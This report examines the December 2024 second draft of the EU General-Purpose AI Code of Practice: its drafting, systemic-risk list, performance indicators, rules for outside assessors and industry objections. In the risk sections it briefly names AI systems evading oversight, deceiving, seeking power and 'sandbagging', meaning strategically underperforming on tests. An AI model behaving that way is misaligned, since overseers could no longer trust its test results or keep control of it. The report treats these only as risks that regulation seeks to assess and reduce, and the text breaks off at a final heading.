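# The Second Draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (December 2024)

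## How the Code was drafted and what the second draft contained

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes how companies can meet the rules for general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many different systems. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code in three drafts and a final version, which the European Commission received in July 2025. The second draft, dated 19 December 2024, was the first to go into much detail. It contained 21 commitments, a revised list of systemic risks and the first key performance indicators.

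### What the law requires and what a signature proves

The Act places its duties on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- write technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it over on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers;
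- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, though not from the copyright policy or the public summary. They lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk.

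The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to be in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the Commission notice that PubAffairs Bruxelles published as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the EU, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

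Both articles are short, and Article 55 does not specify how often a provider should test, how much effort a test needs or who should run it. In *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, an early 2025 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli wrote that the Act has only high-level provisions on these questions and that the Code was to supply the operational detail.

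Article 56 is the legal basis for such codes, and Articles 53 and 55 allow providers to rely on one to demonstrate compliance. In the preamble of the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, however, providers that sign the Code recognise that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and that providers of systemic-risk models must still deal with risks that emerge where the Code has gaps. Meeting a harmonised European standard would carry more weight because it creates a legal presumption of conformity. The drafters described the Code as a possible bridge until such standards exist.

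A provider that refuses to sign has the same duties as a signatory and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. It forgoes the lighter administrative burden and greater legal certainty that the Commission promised signatories, according to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Even companies that disliked the text had another reason to take part because, as CSIS pointed out, the AI Office could have set the rules itself if no code had been ready by 2 August 2025.

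### The drafting

The AI Office chose the authors, gave them legal and organisational support, and left the writing to them. It held a kick-off meeting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, and split the work among four working groups. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical risk mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Eight vice-chairs brought the number of authors to 13. The AI Office's selection criteria included expertise and independence (having no financial interests in the matter).

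CSIS put industry at roughly 20 percent of participants and described it as divided between providers of systemic-risk models, other providers, companies that build on models, and the open-source community. Civil society was also divided. Groups worried about existential risk wanted strong safety measures for the most advanced models, consumer and human rights organisations cared more about privacy and fundamental rights in the near term, and rightsholders wanted to know what was in the training data. Model providers had one privilege, a series of separate workshops with the chairs.

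The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. Participants had until 28 November to comment in writing, with a week of meetings in between, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). They sent 354 submissions. The second draft followed on 19 December, three weeks after the comment deadline. In those three weeks, the chairs and vice-chairs had to review the submissions, rewrite the text, brief the member states' representatives on the AI Board and appear before a European Parliament working group, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

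### How the draft was built

Commitments 1 and 2 applied to all providers of general-purpose AI models, though the draft kept the Act's open-source exemption for documentation. Commitments 3 to 21 applied only to providers of models with systemic risk.

| Part of the second draft | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | 1 documentation; 2 copyright policy |
| Groundwork on systemic risk | 3 taxonomy (the list of systemic risks); 4 Safety and Security Framework; 5 Model Reports; 6 risk assessment and mitigation along the model's lifecycle |
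| Risk assessment | 7 identification; 8 analysis; 9 evaluation; 10 evidence collection |
| Technical mitigation | 11 safety; 12 security; 13 development and deployment decisions |
| Governance | 14 allocation of responsibility; 15 Framework adherence and adequacy; 16 external risk assessment; 17 serious incident reporting; 18 whistleblowing protections; 19 notifications; 20 documentation; 21 public transparency |

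The Safety and Security Framework in Commitment 4 is a provider's written policy for assessing and reducing systemic risk across its models. A Model Report shows how the provider applied that policy to one model and why releasing that model was justified.

The second draft replaced the first draft's hierarchy of goals, measures and sub-measures with commitments and measures under general objectives, and added key performance indicators (KPIs). A commitment is a general promise, a measure is a specific action that carries it out, and a KPI tracks the action. For instance, Commitment 1 is to document the model. Measure 1.1 is to draw up a listed set of information and keep it current, and Measure 1.2 is to control the quality of that information and protect it from unintended changes. For dangerous capabilities, this structure was meant to be conditional. If a provider found that its model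 had capability X, it would put mitigations Y in place, and KPIs Z would track them.

CSIS found the second draft twice as long as the first and thought it softer on industry in some places and more prescriptive in others. The softer changes included replacing "signatories will" with "signatories commit to" and stating that reporting an incident to the AI Office would not count as an admission of wrongdoing. But providers would have to reassess their Frameworks every six months, rather than annually as in the first draft, although the Act sets no interval. Signatories would also consider giving research teams extra engineers without adding to the workload of existing safety researchers, which CSIS thought feasible, at best, only for large companies.

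The second draft was openly unfinished. It described its KPIs as preliminary and noted that some were quantitative and others more qualitative. Where a KPI was missing, the drafters had run out of time rather than decided to omit it. CSIS wrote that the draft had specific KPIs for each measure, but the draft itself did not claim this. The preamble promised regular review by the AI Office, but the section on how to review and update the Code did not exist yet.

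The Second Draft's most consequential caveat was its assumption that there would be only a few models with systemic risk and only a few providers of them. If that proved wrong, it said, future drafts might need to change significantly, for instance by adding tiers so that the heaviest commitments applied to the most dangerous models. Most of the draft depended on this assumption, since 19 of the 21 commitments applied only to models with systemic risk.

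### The complaint about haste

On the day the draft appeared, the European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, called for the Commission to intervene. CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) contains two separate complaints, one about time and one about authority.

The association said that participants had had only 10 days to review the first draft, and that nobody could tell how the chairs had dealt with hundreds of responses within two weeks. The Commission's dates show slightly more time, with two weeks (10 working days) for comments and three weeks between the deadline and the new draft. But the chairs hardly disputed the substance of the complaint. In their opening statement they cited the short timeframe and said they had concentrated on clarifications, essential detail and proportionality.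 They warned that changes in this draft might not be kept, and that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. They said the feedback had led to "substantial changes" but did not trace particular changes to particular comments, so it was still unclear how they had dealt with the responses.

The chairs defended this by citing the deadline. The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law came into force, and the chairs preferred to show rough work early and collect more comments on it. That is a reasonable way to work to a fixed deadline, but participants must respond to each version without knowing which parts are meant seriously. This burden is presumably heavier for small organisations than for Google.

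The more serious complaint was about authority. CCIA Europe said the draft revived ideas that legislators had explicitly rejected while negotiating the Act, including mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. It also objected to copyright measures beyond the Act's scope and to risks for trade secrets and model security. It warned that the Code could become an undemocratic way of overturning the legislative process.

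The association's two examples are weaker than its general point. CSIS read the draft's approach to outside assessment as a notable concession to industry, because providers would need external assessors before release only in residual cases and the draft stated that it did not create a preapproval regime. On company size, Article 56 of the Act already says that KPIs should reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. CSIS found a better example, which the association's statement does not mention. Measure 10.5 would have had providers ensure that companies building on their models evaluated them as rigorously as the original developer did, which CSIS considered a de facto new obligation beyond the Act.

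CSIS also worried about legitimacy. Independent experts and civil society substantially outnumbered industry, and CSIS thought a code written against the companies that were supposed to sign it would be pointless. CCIA Europe had said more bluntly that adherence was seriously at risk without major improvements in the next draft.

### From the second draft to enforcement

- 15 January 2025: written comments on the second draft were due. Participants had almost four weeks this time, with Christmas in the middle.
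- 11 March 2025: the third draft appeared, about three weeks later than planned. It had 18 commitments, two for all providers and 16 for those with systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Comments were due on 30 March.
- 10 July 2025: the Commission received the final Code, as it announced in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). This was almost ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the rules took effect. The complaint about process now came from the other direction as well. Andrews reported that a group of members of the European Parliament objected to late changes on which nobody had consulted Parliament, while most providers had reportedly seen the full text.
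- 1 August 2025: the Commission published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* recorded. The opinion left the Code non-binding. Digital Policy Alert noted that the AI Board would issue a separate assessment.
- 2 August 2025: the duties began to apply to new models. Providers of models already on the market got until 2 August 2027.
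- 2 August 2026: the Commission's enforcement powers began.

On the day of the endorsement, Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the rest for "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that no Chinese company was on the list. So CCIA Europe's members split, although the text had changed a good deal since the group's warning.

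The European Commission's list of full signatories later shrank from 28 in April 2026 to 21 that September. None of the eight signatories no longer listed was a leading developer. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were still on the list, xAI was still a partial signatory, and Meta was still absent.

Providers' duties began a year before the enforcement powers did, so during that year a provider could be in breach without facing a fine. That ended when enforcement started, as the European Commission confirmed in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office is the only enforcer for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and order corrective measures, and fines go up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson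 Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Providers can also be fined for a false or incomplete answer to an information request (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The AI Office sent its first such requests that same month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, gives the date as 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so this account comes from close to the recipients. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week", which fits Mätzler's date because 24 August was that Monday. A spokesman confirmed the requests to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency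 measures*, also on 26 August. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, which is when the Commission spoke about the letters, not when it sent them.

More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission also wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models protect those models from theft by people or by an AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The best-known laboratories may not have received a letter. Virkkunen said the Commission was already in close dialogue with some providers, and Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, reported that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact with the AI Office.

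## Which risks the draft counted as systemic

A provider's workload under the second draft depended heavily on which risks counted as systemic. The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65). To be systemic, a risk must:

- be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models;
- have a significant impact on the EU market;
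- owe that impact either to the models' reach or to harm, "actual or reasonably foreseeable", in one of five areas: fundamental rights, public health, public security, safety and society as a whole;
- be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The first condition caused nearly all the difficulty. Many harms to fundamental rights come from models that are far from the most advanced. The definition leaves unclear whether it covers only harms that first arise with the most advanced models, or also existing harms that those models make much greater.

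### How the drafters chose

Commitment 3 of the second draft opened with the considerations that the chairs and vice-chairs had used to select systemic risks. Three came from the definition of systemic risk, namely significant impact, reach or negative effects, and a link to high-impact capabilities. They left out spread along the value chain, which returned in the final Code. Another four concerned the nature of the harm, which might arrive faster than defences and decision-makers could respond, set off a cascade of further harms, be very hard to reverse, or let a small group do damage out of proportion to its size. The rest were practical. Major international frameworks should recognise the risk, existing work should show that at least parts of it can be assessed, and a model provider should be able to assess it meaningfully. The drafters accepted that a provider might sometimes be able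 to assess a risk but not reduce it.

The draft did not weight these considerations or say how many of them a risk had to meet. Illegal discrimination made the list although it often builds up slowly, over many separate decisions. The result was five selected risks, which every signatory with a systemic-risk model had to include in its assessment:

- Cyber offence: offensive cyber capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The examples were automated discovery of vulnerabilities, writing exploits and scaling up attacks.
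- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: enabling attacks with such weapons, for instance by making it significantly easier for malicious actors to design, develop, acquire or use them. Legitimate research was left alone.
- Large-scale, harmful manipulation: manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values and is specific to high-impact capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion. Large-scale election interference was one example.
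- Large-scale, illegal discrimination: discrimination that results from a model's propensities, for instance when many organisations use the model for high-stakes automated decisions. Intentional misuse and lawful expression did not count.
- Loss of human oversight: inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI, with a threat to public safety or a chance of setting off other systemic risks. Examples included evading oversight, a tendency to "deceive", and the ability to automate AI research.

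Discrimination fit the list least well. The draft traced it to propensities, meaning tendencies in how a model behaves, but its first consideration asked for a link to high-impact capabilities, and bias is not a capability in the ordinary sense. The next draft dropped discrimination from the required list and gave this condition as part of the explanation.

The draft listed "additional risks for consideration" below the five. One group covered infrastructure and reliability, such as major accidents or a single point of failure when everyone relies on the same few models. Another covered fundamental rights, including privacy, surveillance and the spread of illegal content. A third covered any other large-scale effects, including those on economic stability, the environment and animal welfare.

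The draft is unclear about how seriously a provider had to take this second list. In Section 3.3, signatories "commit to considering" the additional risks when looking for further systemic ones. In Commitment 7, which sets out the identification process, they are only "invited to draw from" these risks. The chairs had warned that they had not made all the parts of the draft fit together, and this is presumably an example.

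### Why a capability is not a risk

The draft separately listed sources of risk for providers to consider when analysing a risk they had already identified. The list covered capabilities (such as long-horizon planning or self-replication), propensities (such as discriminatory bias or "power-seeking") and the context of deployment (such as the number of users, access to tools, or how easily someone could remove the guardrails).

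The chairs explained that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". Many are useful, and a model can have one without posing a systemic risk. For example, a company can use a model that is very good at finding software flaws to check its own code, which makes attacks harder. The same model poses a risk when attackers can get it, its safeguards are easy to remove and defenders cannot patch fast enough. Two providers could therefore measure the same capability and reach different conclusions about risk, depending on how they release their models.

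This partly corrected the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), which had headed the same list "dangerous model capabilities" and counted the automation of AI research as a systemic risk of its own. The second draft dropped the word "dangerous" from the heading and treated automated research as one of the capabilities that could lead to a loss of oversight.

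### What the first draft already had

The first draft required signatories to treat six risks as systemic. Besides folding automated AI research into another category, the second draft changed the list in these ways:

- "Loss of control" became "loss of human oversight".
- "Persuasion and manipulation" became "large-scale, harmful manipulation". Disinformation, loss of trust in the media and the homogenisation of knowledge dropped out of the description.
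- Cyber offence had covered finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in general, and now required the prospect of large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
- Discrimination went from one line to a full description with the exclusion for intentional misuse.

So the required list became narrower, though no subject vanished from it entirely.

Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) wrote in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* that the Code had two tiers of risk from the beginning, and the text of the first draft supports them. The draft listed six risks, followed by a sentence that signatories "may identify further systemic risks", with accidents, privacy infringements, surveillance and other harms as suggestions. These suggestions were in substance a second tier, though not yet a list with its own heading. The second draft strengthened this tier on paper, since the first draft's "may" imposed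 no obligation.

### A hard case: intimate images

In the first draft, the chairs asked how the taxonomy should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and with AI-generated sexual images of real people made without their consent. In the second, they named both among the additional risks, under fundamental rights.

None of the five selected risks covers the case. The discrimination risk excludes intentional misuse, so it would not apply even if nearly all the victims were women. The provider therefore has to decide for itself whether to add the risk, using the draft's considerations.

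Most of the draft's considerations favour adding this risk. The images spread quickly, victims cannot get them back, and a few users can harm many people. The provider can also test whether the model refuses such requests and check what is in the training data. But the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, since much weaker image generators can produce the same kind of images, so a provider could reasonably argue for leaving it out.

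The provider had to define risk tiers for the risk, including a level it considered unacceptable, and then analyse how the harm could come about and how large it might be, only if it chose to include the risk. Commitment 7 did not require a justification for leaving it out, although the preamble stated that gaps in the Code did not release signatories from dealing with systemic risks. A specialised image generator below the Act's compute threshold would normally fall outside this part of the Code, unless the Commission designated it as a model with systemic risk.

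### Objections to the list

Some critics thought the list too short. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the drafters to name "violations of fundamental rights at scale" as a systemic risk, which would probably have brought the intimate images into the required group. It also complained that the second draft used phrases like "are encouraged" 30 times. Commitment 7 used that phrase for looking beyond the five selected risks.

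Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open AI models, commented on the first draft in *EU AI Act*. It expected work on the listed categories to leave fewer resources for risks with better recent evidence. It also doubted that anyone could handle those risks properly by looking at a model without its context. Adding these risks to the required list would help if they get too little attention, but a model provider may be the wrong party to assess them if they depend on context.

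The AI Office also questioned whether all of the list belonged in the Code. In a note at the head of Commitment 3, it pointed out that "systemic risk" is a basic concept of the Act and must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. It suggested that parts of the taxonomy "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. The concern was sensible because the Code is voluntary, and Meta later refused to sign it. But Article 56 of the Act expressly says that codes should help identify the type and nature of systemic risks, and the list stayed in the Code.

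### The third draft and the fight over fundamental rights

After 336 submissions on the second draft, the chairs cut the selected risks to four. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues moved discrimination to a second list, now called "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy, intimate images and child abuse material. They said they had focused the required list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws dealt with them better. The third draft also restored the earlier name "loss of control".

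Rights groups described the second list as optional, which fairly describes its likely effect but not quite its text. Measure II.3.1 required a signatory to select any other reasonably foreseeable systemic risk that was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. This was firmer than the second draft's invitation. Defining risk tiers for these other risks did become plainly optional, and the passage that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues quoted to show the downgrade was about tiers. Still, the condition that a risk be specific to those capabilities gave a provider an easy reason to select none.

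The Act's negotiators for the European Parliament and the Spanish Council presidency protested to Virkkunen in a letter made public on 25 March 2025. According to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues, they argued that risks can result from large-scale adoption alone, not only from high-impact capabilities. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter signed by groups including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, followed within days. It warned that the draft had replaced an investigation of risks with a selection by the provider, and that outside assessors would then examine only the risks the provider had selected.

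The fullest legal argument is in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by CDT Europe, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. CDT Europe pointed out that Recital 110 of the Act names harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy among the systemic risks, and that the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. It also argued that the Commission may set aside a technical standard that neglects those rights, so it would be odd to accept a code that did the same. These critics are not wholly independent of one another, since Lazaro Cabrera works for CDT Europe, which signed the civil society letter, as did Harris.

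Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of DeepSeek's R1 model. It fell below the compute threshold, according to DeepSeek's figures, but the Commission could still designate it because of its number of users. The provider of a model placed in the stricter class for its reach could then decline to assess the harms that come from that reach.

On the wording alone, the chairs had a good case. Article 3(65), as the negotiators agreed it, includes reach among the things that can make an impact significant, but still requires a link to high-impact capabilities. However, the chairs' reading leaves almost nothing of "fundamental rights" in the definition and fits poorly with Recital 110, which makes it hard to accept as what the law means. CDT also cited research in which larger language models became more prejudiced against African-American English while understanding it better. One finding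 cannot show that all bias grows with capability, but it is enough to make a blanket exclusion look wrong.

### Who can assess a harm that depends on use?

The chairs' other reason was practical. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends on how an employer uses it, which the provider may never learn. The Act's separate rules for AI systems, meaning the finished products, seem the natural place to address such harms.

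CDT went through the other laws and found gaps in each:

- A product built on a systemic-risk model may fall outside the Act's categories for regulated systems, so that those rules do not apply.
- Where the product is high-risk, its maker must manage only the risks it can reduce through the product's design or technical information, and it usually cannot change the underlying model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, those with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU.
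- The Digital Markets Act applies to designated gatekeepers and has no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.
- How the EU's data protection law applies to a model depends on a case-by-case assessment.

CDT overstated parts of its case, for example by claiming that the third draft omitted environmental risk altogether, when the draft's second list included it. But its main point was persuasive, because a company that buys access to a model cannot retrain it and often knows little about its data.

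Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, which have their own safety standards so that nobody has to certify every car built around them. The comparison works well for intimate images. As Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues noted, providers are often the only ones who can inspect and clean their training data. Outsiders found child abuse material in LAION-5B, a large image dataset, only because the dataset was open. The comparison works less well for hiring, where a provider can test whether a model rates similar applicants differently but cannot see what an employer does with the ratings. That is a reason to divide the work between the provider and the employer, and the second draft had already allowed for risks that a provider could assess but not reduce.

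### Where the list ended up

The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), kept four required risks, and discrimination is not one of them. But it changed how signatories must look for other risks. Under Measure 2.1, they compile a list of risks that could be systemic, working from all five kinds of harm in the Act's definition, including harm to fundamental rights. They then analyse the nature and sources of these risks and decide which are systemic. Non-discrimination, privacy and intimate images are among the examples that signatories "will draw upon" in compiling the list.

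| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control or oversight | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Within loss of oversight | Within loss of control | Within loss of control |
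| Illegal discrimination | Required | Required | Second list | Example to draw upon |
| Non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Second list | Second list | Example to draw upon |

The final Code restored the investigation that the rights groups wanted, but not the definition of systemic risk they wanted. A link to high-impact capabilities is still an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, along with significant impact on the market and spread along the value chain. Reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, as are speed, cascading effects and irreversibility. The provider in the example must now analyse the risk from intimate images, but can still conclude that it is not systemic because weaker models also produce them.

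Even required risks such as harmful manipulation needed more work after companies had signed the final Code. The Code describes this risk as strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories spent part of its third meeting on how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios.

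## How risk was to be managed, measured and checked by outsiders

The second draft required providers to identify their systemic risks, starting with five that it selected, and to put each one through a procedure that ran from before training until the model was withdrawn. It set about 20 percentage targets for this procedure but let each provider decide how much risk to accept.

### From the Framework to the day of release

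The provider first had to write its Safety and Security Framework, which had to be in place before the final training run. The Framework defined tiers for each risk. The provider could base these on a model's capabilities, a harmful scenario, expected harm or a mixture, but at least one tier had to mark a level of risk it considered unacceptable. It then had to match safeguards to each tier, explain when they were likely to fail, and say where no safeguard existed yet. It also had to estimate when its models would reach each higher tier, though it could give a range of dates.

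Commitment 4 gave no example of a tier. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later gave one for cyber offence, only to illustrate the format. In that example, a model would reach the unacceptable tier if it could completely automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost.

Testing ran alongside the model's development:

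- Before training, the provider prepared its evaluations and told the evaluators what was coming.
- During training, it assessed the model at milestones set in advance, for instance at every two- to four-fold increase in effective computing power.
- Before deployment, including deployment inside the company, it ran evaluations and finished documenting the evidence.
- After deployment, it repeated the assessment at least every six months, and sooner after a serious incident or the discovery of a flaw in an earlier test.

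An evaluation shows only the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model. The draft therefore required state-of-the-art elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it, giving it tools or switching off its safeguards. Testers had to match what a realistic attacker could achieve and guard against "sandbagging", where a model strategically underperforms on a test. Because testers could still miss some abilities, the provider had to add a considerable safety margin when it used the results to choose safeguards.

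The provider then compared the results with its tiers. Its Framework had to state when insufficient safeguards would stop further development or deployment, and the conditions for resuming. Commitment 11 listed possible safeguards, such as filtering the training data or restricting access to vetted users, but required none in particular. Commitment 12 was stricter, requiring providers to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft in line with SL3, a security level from the research organisation RAND that the draft linked to well-resourced non-state attackers.

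Finally, the provider explained its decision in a Model Report, which compared the risk with and without safeguards and stated when its conclusions would no longer hold. The provider had to give the AI Office the report by the time the model went on the market, so the Office could first see the evidence on the day of release. The draft encouraged providers to send the report two weeks earlier, but the chairs did not require this because companies feared that an earlier deadline would imply a need for approval.

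### Measuring effort in percentages

The key performance indicators were supposed to show whether a provider had done all this properly. Many simply asked for 100 percent of something, such as the share of identified risks with an unacceptable tier. Others set more unusual targets:

| What the indicator tracked | Main target | Lower target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of highest-tier evaluations that are state of the art | 80% | 50% for lower risk tiers |
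| Share of highest-tier evaluations with a successful reproduction | 50% | None |
| Engineering hours on elicitation for the highest tiers, relative to the largest internal non-safety project | 75% | 33% for lower risk tiers |
| Share of research hours spent on exploratory safety work | 10% | 0% for SMEs and providers that release only open-source models |
| Share of evaluations that are fully portable, so that other researchers can easily run them | 25% | 0% for SMEs |
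| Parties that receive guidance on good practice | 10 | 0 for SMEs |
| New evaluation tools shared with at least five other providers or evaluators | 3 | 0 for SMEs and providers that substantially release open-source models |

The draft counted a method as "state of the art" if most AI safety researchers would accept it as one of the best indicators available. Benchmarks on which models already scored near the maximum did not qualify.

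Suppose a provider's Model Report relies on 20 evaluations for the highest risk tier, and 14 of them, or 70 percent, are state of the art. The provider misses the 80 percent target. It could replace two of the six weaker tests with state-of-the-art ones, which would give 16 out of 20 and just meet the target. Or it could drop three of the weaker tests, which would give 14 out of 17, or 82 percent. Dropping tests takes less work and scores higher, but leaves the provider with less evidence than before.

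A test that falls short of the state of the art can still turn up something unexpected, and the indicator did not count that, though the loss may be small if the three tests were nearly worthless. The draft's requirement that the Model Report include the results of the risk assessment would have helped a little, because it makes it hard for a provider to justify hiding tests it had already run. It would be much harder to catch a provider that did not run them on its next model.

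The drafters had set out to avoid this. One of their principles, much the same as one in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, was that indicators should be "robust against misspecification or any attempts of circumvention", partly by avoiding unnecessary proxies. Yet the share of good tests is a proxy for how well a provider understands its model, and hours worked are a worse proxy. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that a fixed percentage of engineering hours would lock in current methods when providers should be automating work such as red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). This is a good objection, because a provider that automated half of its elicitation would appear to have halved its effort.

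One indicator set a target of 50 percent for licensees reporting "actionable evidence" about the highest risk tiers, so a provider would have missed it if its customers found nothing worth reporting. Another unsigned paper in the register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, argued that the indicators "set perverse incentives" and would distract from real safety. It gave no examples, though they are easy to find.

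### When a provider needed an outside assessor

The first draft already had a measure on independent expert assessment. According to the chairs, some respondents wanted it stricter and others wanted it entirely voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified assessors and that the measure could become a pre-approval regime in practice. Other participants insisted on mandatory outside testing before release.

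The second draft's compromise was Measure 16.1, which applied separately to each systemic risk. A provider had to bring in a qualified outside assessor before release if either of these conditions held:

- it could not provide sufficient evidence that the model posed no additional risk beyond that of systemic-risk models already on the EU market;
- it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the assessment required sensitive national security information.

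Assessors needed expertise in the risk, adequate information security and sufficient independence from the provider, unless the AI Office had already recognised them. A provider could reject their conclusions, but had to record the disagreement in the Model Report. A provider that searched early and in good faith but found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why.

Under the draft, a provider could release a lightly updated copy of a model it already sold in the EU without an outside risk assessment, as long as it had the expertise to assess the risks itself. The draft accepted similarity between the two models as evidence of no additional risk if their architecture, training, capabilities and safeguards matched so closely that most AI safety researchers would expect a very similar risk profile.

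Suppose the new model can find and exploit software flaws without human help, and no model on the market can. The provider would struggle to show that the cyber risk is no greater than before, so it needs an outside assessor for that risk. It may not need one for chemical weapons if nothing relevant to them has changed. If no qualified assessor is available, the provider tests the cyber risk itself and justifies this in writing.

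This fallback is the weakest part of the measure. Qualified assessors are likely to be scarcest for the newest capabilities, where a second opinion would be most valuable, and the draft set no further consequence if none were available. The comparison with the market also has a problem, because a new model could be as dangerous as one already on sale and still add no risk in the draft's sense.

Measure 16.2 covered the period after release and was less controversial. Providers of closed models had to set up a safe harbour to protect outside researchers from legal or financial consequences if they acted in good faith and followed the rules for access. Under the measure's indicators, researchers were to get access within 30 days of a formal request and be free to publish their findings after a 60-day notification period. Providers could also give access by releasing a model under a free and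 open-source licence.

### What the providers wanted changed

*Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper by providers of general-purpose models in the same lobby register, contains the most detailed objections. It proposed making outside assessment before release optional, and encouraged only when both conditions of Measure 16.1 held. This would have removed most of the measure. For example, the provider of the new hacking model would not even have been encouraged to bring in an outside assessor if it had a good security team of its own.

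The paper also described deeper access for evaluators as a "red line". It opposed white-box and grey-box access, which let testers see all or part of a model's inner workings, and "non-restrictive" access after release. It called for limiting access to an API (the interface through which customers' software uses a model) and denying assessors the right to publish their results. The security concern is reasonable, since each additional person with access to the weights could leak them. But the paper overstated the draft's requirement, which was only that signatories work towards giving more evaluators such access after weighing the security risks. Assessors who need the provider's permission to publish also give the public much less assurance.

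The second draft did not require providers to get the AI Office's agreement before releasing a model, so fears of pre-approval had little basis. The argument for mandatory testing was stronger, because providers have an interest in finding their own models safe enough.

The providers had a better case against routine reassessment. They wanted new evaluations when something material changed, rather than every six months, and they wanted to drop Commitment 15, which required them to assess twice a year whether the Framework was adequate. Both papers argued that this work would take safety staff away from more useful tasks. Neither quantified the effect, but repeating every highest-tier evaluation on an unchanged model seems wasteful unless methods have improved or people have found new ways to use the model. The draft already had separate triggers for a major change in circumstances.

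The joint paper also proposed removing the duty to share evaluation tools, citing intellectual property and competition, and rejected rules on how a company organises its risk management. It warned about disclosing where model weights are stored, although the draft called for a register of those places without requiring its publication.

### Two responses from outside the industry

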